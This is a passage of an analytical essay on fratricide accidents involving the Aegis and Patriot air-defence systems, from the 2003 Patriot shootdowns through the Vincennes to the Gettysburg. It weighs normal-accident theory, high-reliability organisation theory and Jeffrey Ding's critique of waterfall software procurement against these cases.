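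Scharre thinks the main difference between Aegis and Patriot is who writes the rules. Months before an Aegis ship sails, its officers draft instructions for the computer that suit the region and the enemy they expect. They test these with the weapons switched off, and only the captain can authorise their use. Patriot crews in 2003 chose among a few modes whose rules engineers had written years earlier. Scharre slightly overstates this contrast, because the crew that shot down the Tornado could have narrowed the classification criteria from their own console, although nobody had told them to.

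The people also differed in experience. The training centre's commander, Captain Pete Galluch, had 18 years' experience when he took charge of his own Aegis ship. Scharre writes that the officer who decided to fire on the Tornado was a 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training. Hawley, the Army psychologist, told Scharre that Aegis crews learn from using their system at sea every day, while deployed Patriot crews mostly watch their screens. Hawley thought the Army "too sloppy an organization" to insist on the rigour that such weapons need.

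*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, takes this contrast further. It finds that the two systems had very similar modes, but that the Army had built in a bias towards trusting the machine and the Navy one towards trusting people. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default, and soldiers learned routines rather than judgment. The Navy assigned several sailors to identify each track, even when the computer could do it. The study argues that both approaches carry risks, and that the *Vincennes* shows sceptical crews can still misread a computer's correct output.

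The timing of their evidence weakens that argument. Their main document for the Navy's attitude is a training manual from 1991, and Scharre visited decades after the *Vincennes* incident, so the culture they describe may well be a result of the shootdown. In 1984 the Navy's own testers dismissed a criticism of their trials by pointing out that Aegis could run fully automatically, which does not suggest a bias towards people.

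The manual is also less reassuring than Kahn and colleagues imply. It warns sailors that IFF equipment may be faulty and advises them to send aircraft to look at a contact that does not reply. But if time is short, it says, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy." A sailor who followed this advice would doubt the equipment but still treat a missing reply as proof of an enemy. Thirty-three years later, the *Gettysburg* had faulty IFF, little time and jets it had labelled "unknown".

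Scharre suggests that more automation might have saved Flight 655, because a system with well-written rules would not have fired on a climbing aircraft sending a civilian code on an airline route. Software would have read the altitude correctly, but the captain would have had to approve the rules beforehand, and his orders warned of attackers who behaved normally until the last moment. A rule that always spared such aircraft would also have protected an attacker disguised as an airliner. Scharre also writes that an Iranian F-14 took off close to the airliner and the crew confused the two tracks, whereas Admiral Fogarty traced the military code to an aircraft that was probably on the ground.

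The Navy's 30 years without an accident are weaker evidence than they look, for the same reason that the Patriot rates need care. For most of that time, Aegis ships rarely had to decide whether to shoot at an approaching aircraft. That changed in the Red Sea, where the Navy sent more than 30 warships into sustained combat. According to Air Force Times, the Houthis had tried to attack Navy forces more than 200 times before the *Gettysburg* fired. Two mistaken shots on one night, after that many attacks, still compare well with Patriot's two in eleven engagements, though attacks and engagements are not the same thing. The difference between the services is probably partly real, but much of the Navy's safety record was due to peace.

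### Normal accidents and the *Vincennes*

Charles Perrow developed his theory of normal accidents from the accident at Three Mile Island. He argued that accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Parts of a complex system affect one another in ways that the operators can't see or predict, and tight coupling lets trouble in one part spread to others before anyone can step in. At Three Mile Island the first chain of failures took 13 seconds, and the operators needed more than two hours to discover that a valve had stuck open.

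The theory predicts that small faults will combine in unexpected ways, and that safety devices will sometimes make things worse by adding complexity. The F/A-18 shooting near Karbala closely fits these predictions, in the probable source of the false missile and in how the standby safeguard did harm.

Scharre considers both Patriot shootings normal accidents and takes their different causes as evidence that more were waiting to happen. But an army that fielded a weapon with several known faults would also have accidents with different causes. The Tornado case in particular involved an overly broad classification rule, unreliable IFF and missing codes, each of which was dangerous even without a surprising interaction.

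The *Vincennes* fits less well because it was not very tightly coupled. According to Rochlin, Captain Rogers held his fire for a minute or two after he received permission to engage. Nothing inside the ship forced the launch. The time pressure came from the approaching aircraft rather than from a fault spreading quickly through a machine.

Rochlin uses Perrow's idea of coupling in his study of the *Vincennes*, but he bases his main argument on the political scientist Martin Landau's distinction between management and control. Management means accepting that one's picture of events is uncertain and continually correcting it, as an outfielder does while running to catch a high ball. Control, which works only if the model is right, means fitting events to a model made in advance and keeping them on course. Rochlin thinks Aegis pushed its crew towards control, so that they reacted to the approaching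 aircraft as part of a script they were already following.

Rochlin had watched air-defence teams on American aircraft carriers, where one tactical action officer combines information from many sources into a single picture. Sailors call this "having the bubble". On the *Vincennes*, Rochlin argues, that officer had become one more source of information, and the captain, who had the authority to approve a shot, lacked the expert's grasp of what was going on. This describes the reliance on second-hand reports very well. But the comparison is less fair than it seems, because Rochlin saw the carrier teams only in training and exercises, and he compared their normal practice with another ship's worst few minutes.

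Rochlin also distinguishes between overlooking a real signal, as he thinks the *Stark*'s crew did, and accepting a false one and reading one's own assumptions into it, as on the *Vincennes*. Training operators to avoid one error can encourage the other. A Navy that punishes captains for missing an attack should expect more of them to mistake harmless contacts for attackers.

### High-reliability organisations

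Rochlin was one of a group of researchers who asked why some organisations that do dangerous work have so few accidents. They studied carrier flight decks and air traffic control and found experienced people, constant attention to what might fail, and a habit of learning from near misses. Authority in these organisations can move to whoever knows most about the problem, regardless of rank.

Scharre's most impressive example is the Navy's submarine safety programme. From 1915 to 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, or one every three years. It then began strictly inspecting every part that keeps a submarine watertight and able to surface. It has never lost a submarine certified under that programme. If Perrow's theory means that every complex and tightly coupled system must have disasters at a noticeable rate, this record is strong evidence against it.

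Inspectors can test a submarine's valves against a fixed standard, but air-defence crews have to judge whether an unidentified aircraft means to attack, and an enemy can change tactics. The crews must also balance two dangers, because extra caution about shooting at friends makes it more likely that an enemy missile will get through. *Machine Failing* makes a similar point about the carrier studies, in which safety did not have to compete with the demands of combat.

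This theory predicts that crews with the same equipment will do better or worse according to their experience and habits. The 2003 evidence supports it. Alpha Battery's officers held their fire without needing new software, and so did those of another battery a day after the F/A-18 shooting. Time and distance also helped Alpha Battery, so habit alone does not explain its restraint.

The *Gettysburg* accident is harder to explain with the theory. Hawley had told Scharre that senior officers in the Aegis community were "absolutely paranoid" about another *Vincennes*, and under the theory that sort of worry is a protection. A supporter could answer that the cruiser had stopped practising with its carrier and had come to accept broken equipment. This is reasonable, but it is an explanation made after the accident. If an organisation counts as highly reliable only until something goes wrong, the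 theory can't be refuted. To test it, investigators would have to judge a unit's habits before knowing its record.

### Software bought without its users

Jeffrey Ding thinks both theories start too late. They cover how armed forces use a weapon, whereas he traces accidents to the contractors and procurement officials who settled its design years before. In the "waterfall" method, engineers write the requirements, then design, build and test the software in that order, and soldiers or sailors try it only near the end. According to Ding, this means that displays turn out to be confusing, nobody learns how crews will really use the system, and faults are too expensive to fix by the time users find them.

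For Aegis, Ding relies on Matt Jaffe, the engineer who had asked for a rate-of-climb display. Jaffe told him that the contractor, RCA, sent the Navy a requirements document and got a single meeting of a few hours in return. Ding also counted names in Fogarty's report, which mentions Captain Rogers more than 70 times in 153 pages but never mentions RCA, even though the inquiry recommended changes to the displays.

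Ding adds two cases to those of the *Vincennes* and the Patriot. In 2017 the destroyer *John S. McCain* collided with a tanker near Singapore after confusion over touch-screen controls that let different stations take over the steering. Ten sailors died. During the evacuation of Kabul in 2021, the US Air Force planned flights with software whose programmers worked closely with its users. When the number of flights overloaded the software, the programmers repaired it within 12 hours. This comparison is useful because it includes a success, but the Kabul software scheduled transport planes and did not have to tell friends from enemies. Ding also doubts that such rapid changes would suit nuclear command systems.

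His account of the *Vincennes* displays is persuasive, though Jaffe's story complicates it. Jaffe had served in combat on ships with older versions of the equipment, so the company did hear from somebody who knew what a crew needed. The problem was that nobody with authority, including his managers, would act on his advice. More meetings with sailors might have changed the managers' minds.

Ding blames the Patriot incidents on IFF technology that he says Raytheon developed. The Defense Science Board, however, criticized the Mode 4 IFF system as a whole, which depends on transponders in every service's aircraft, including the British transponder that failed. Asking Patriot crews about their consoles earlier would not have fixed Mode 4, but it might well have produced narrower classification rules that crews could adjust more easily.

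If, as Ding writes, the waterfall method was typical of military software, it also can't by itself explain why some systems had disastrous accidents and others did not, or why two Patriot batteries with the same program behaved differently. It can explain why all these systems carried more risk than necessary, which is a more modest claim and probably true.

### Where the cases separate the theories

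The three theories overlap, and *Machine Failing* allows that bad procurement may produce the complexity that Perrow fears. The theories still lead people to expect different things.

| Theory | Where the trouble starts | What the accident looks like | What should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal accidents | In the structure of the system | Small faults combine in a way nobody predicted | A simpler system with more slack, or none at all |
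| High-reliability organisations | In the training and habits of the people using it | A crew fails to contain a manageable problem | Experience, practice and learning from near misses |
| Ding's theory of software development | In decisions made years before anyone uses it | A fault that users could have pointed out reaches the battlefield | Users who take part from the start |

A good test of the theories is whether anyone knew of the fault beforehand. The Army knew that IFF was unreliable and that Patriot misclassified aircraft, and the failure to act on this favours the two theories that treat accidents as preventable. Perrow's theory is strongest on the false missile near Karbala, as Ding concedes. But soldiers had seen false missiles weeks earlier, so the surprise was the origin of the fault and the effect of the standby order, not the existence of false tracks.

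The *Gettysburg* case offers some support for each theory, so it is little help in choosing between them. Several faults coincided, the crew had practised too little with the carrier, and software problems had spread across the fleet before the Navy paid to fix them. The uncensored report might be more helpful if it showed who knew about the IFF fault, when they knew and why they did not tell the people on watch.

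Perrow's theory is the closest to what computer scientists argued in the 1980s. CPSR and Brian Cantwell Smith both used Three Mile Island as an example, and Parnas's argument that software has too many states to test resembles Perrow's about interactions that nobody can foresee. Rochlin has a direct link to the computer scientists because his notes cite *Computers in Battle*. His complaint that control depends on a model being right is also very close to Smith's account of what a program is.

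Smith and Perrow were describing different problems. Perrow's accidents need many parts with fast connections between them, while Smith's moonrise example needs only one wrong assumption, which even a simple program can contain. Ding is closer to Smith, because both describe software that meets its requirements and still fails the people who depend on it. But Ding expects that users who are involved early will find many of the bad assumptions, while Smith thought that some would always remain.

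The high-reliability researchers were more hopeful about people than Smith or Parnas were. Some of the best evidence for the researchers' view comes from a case the critics themselves used, in which duty officers doubted the false attack warning of June 1980.
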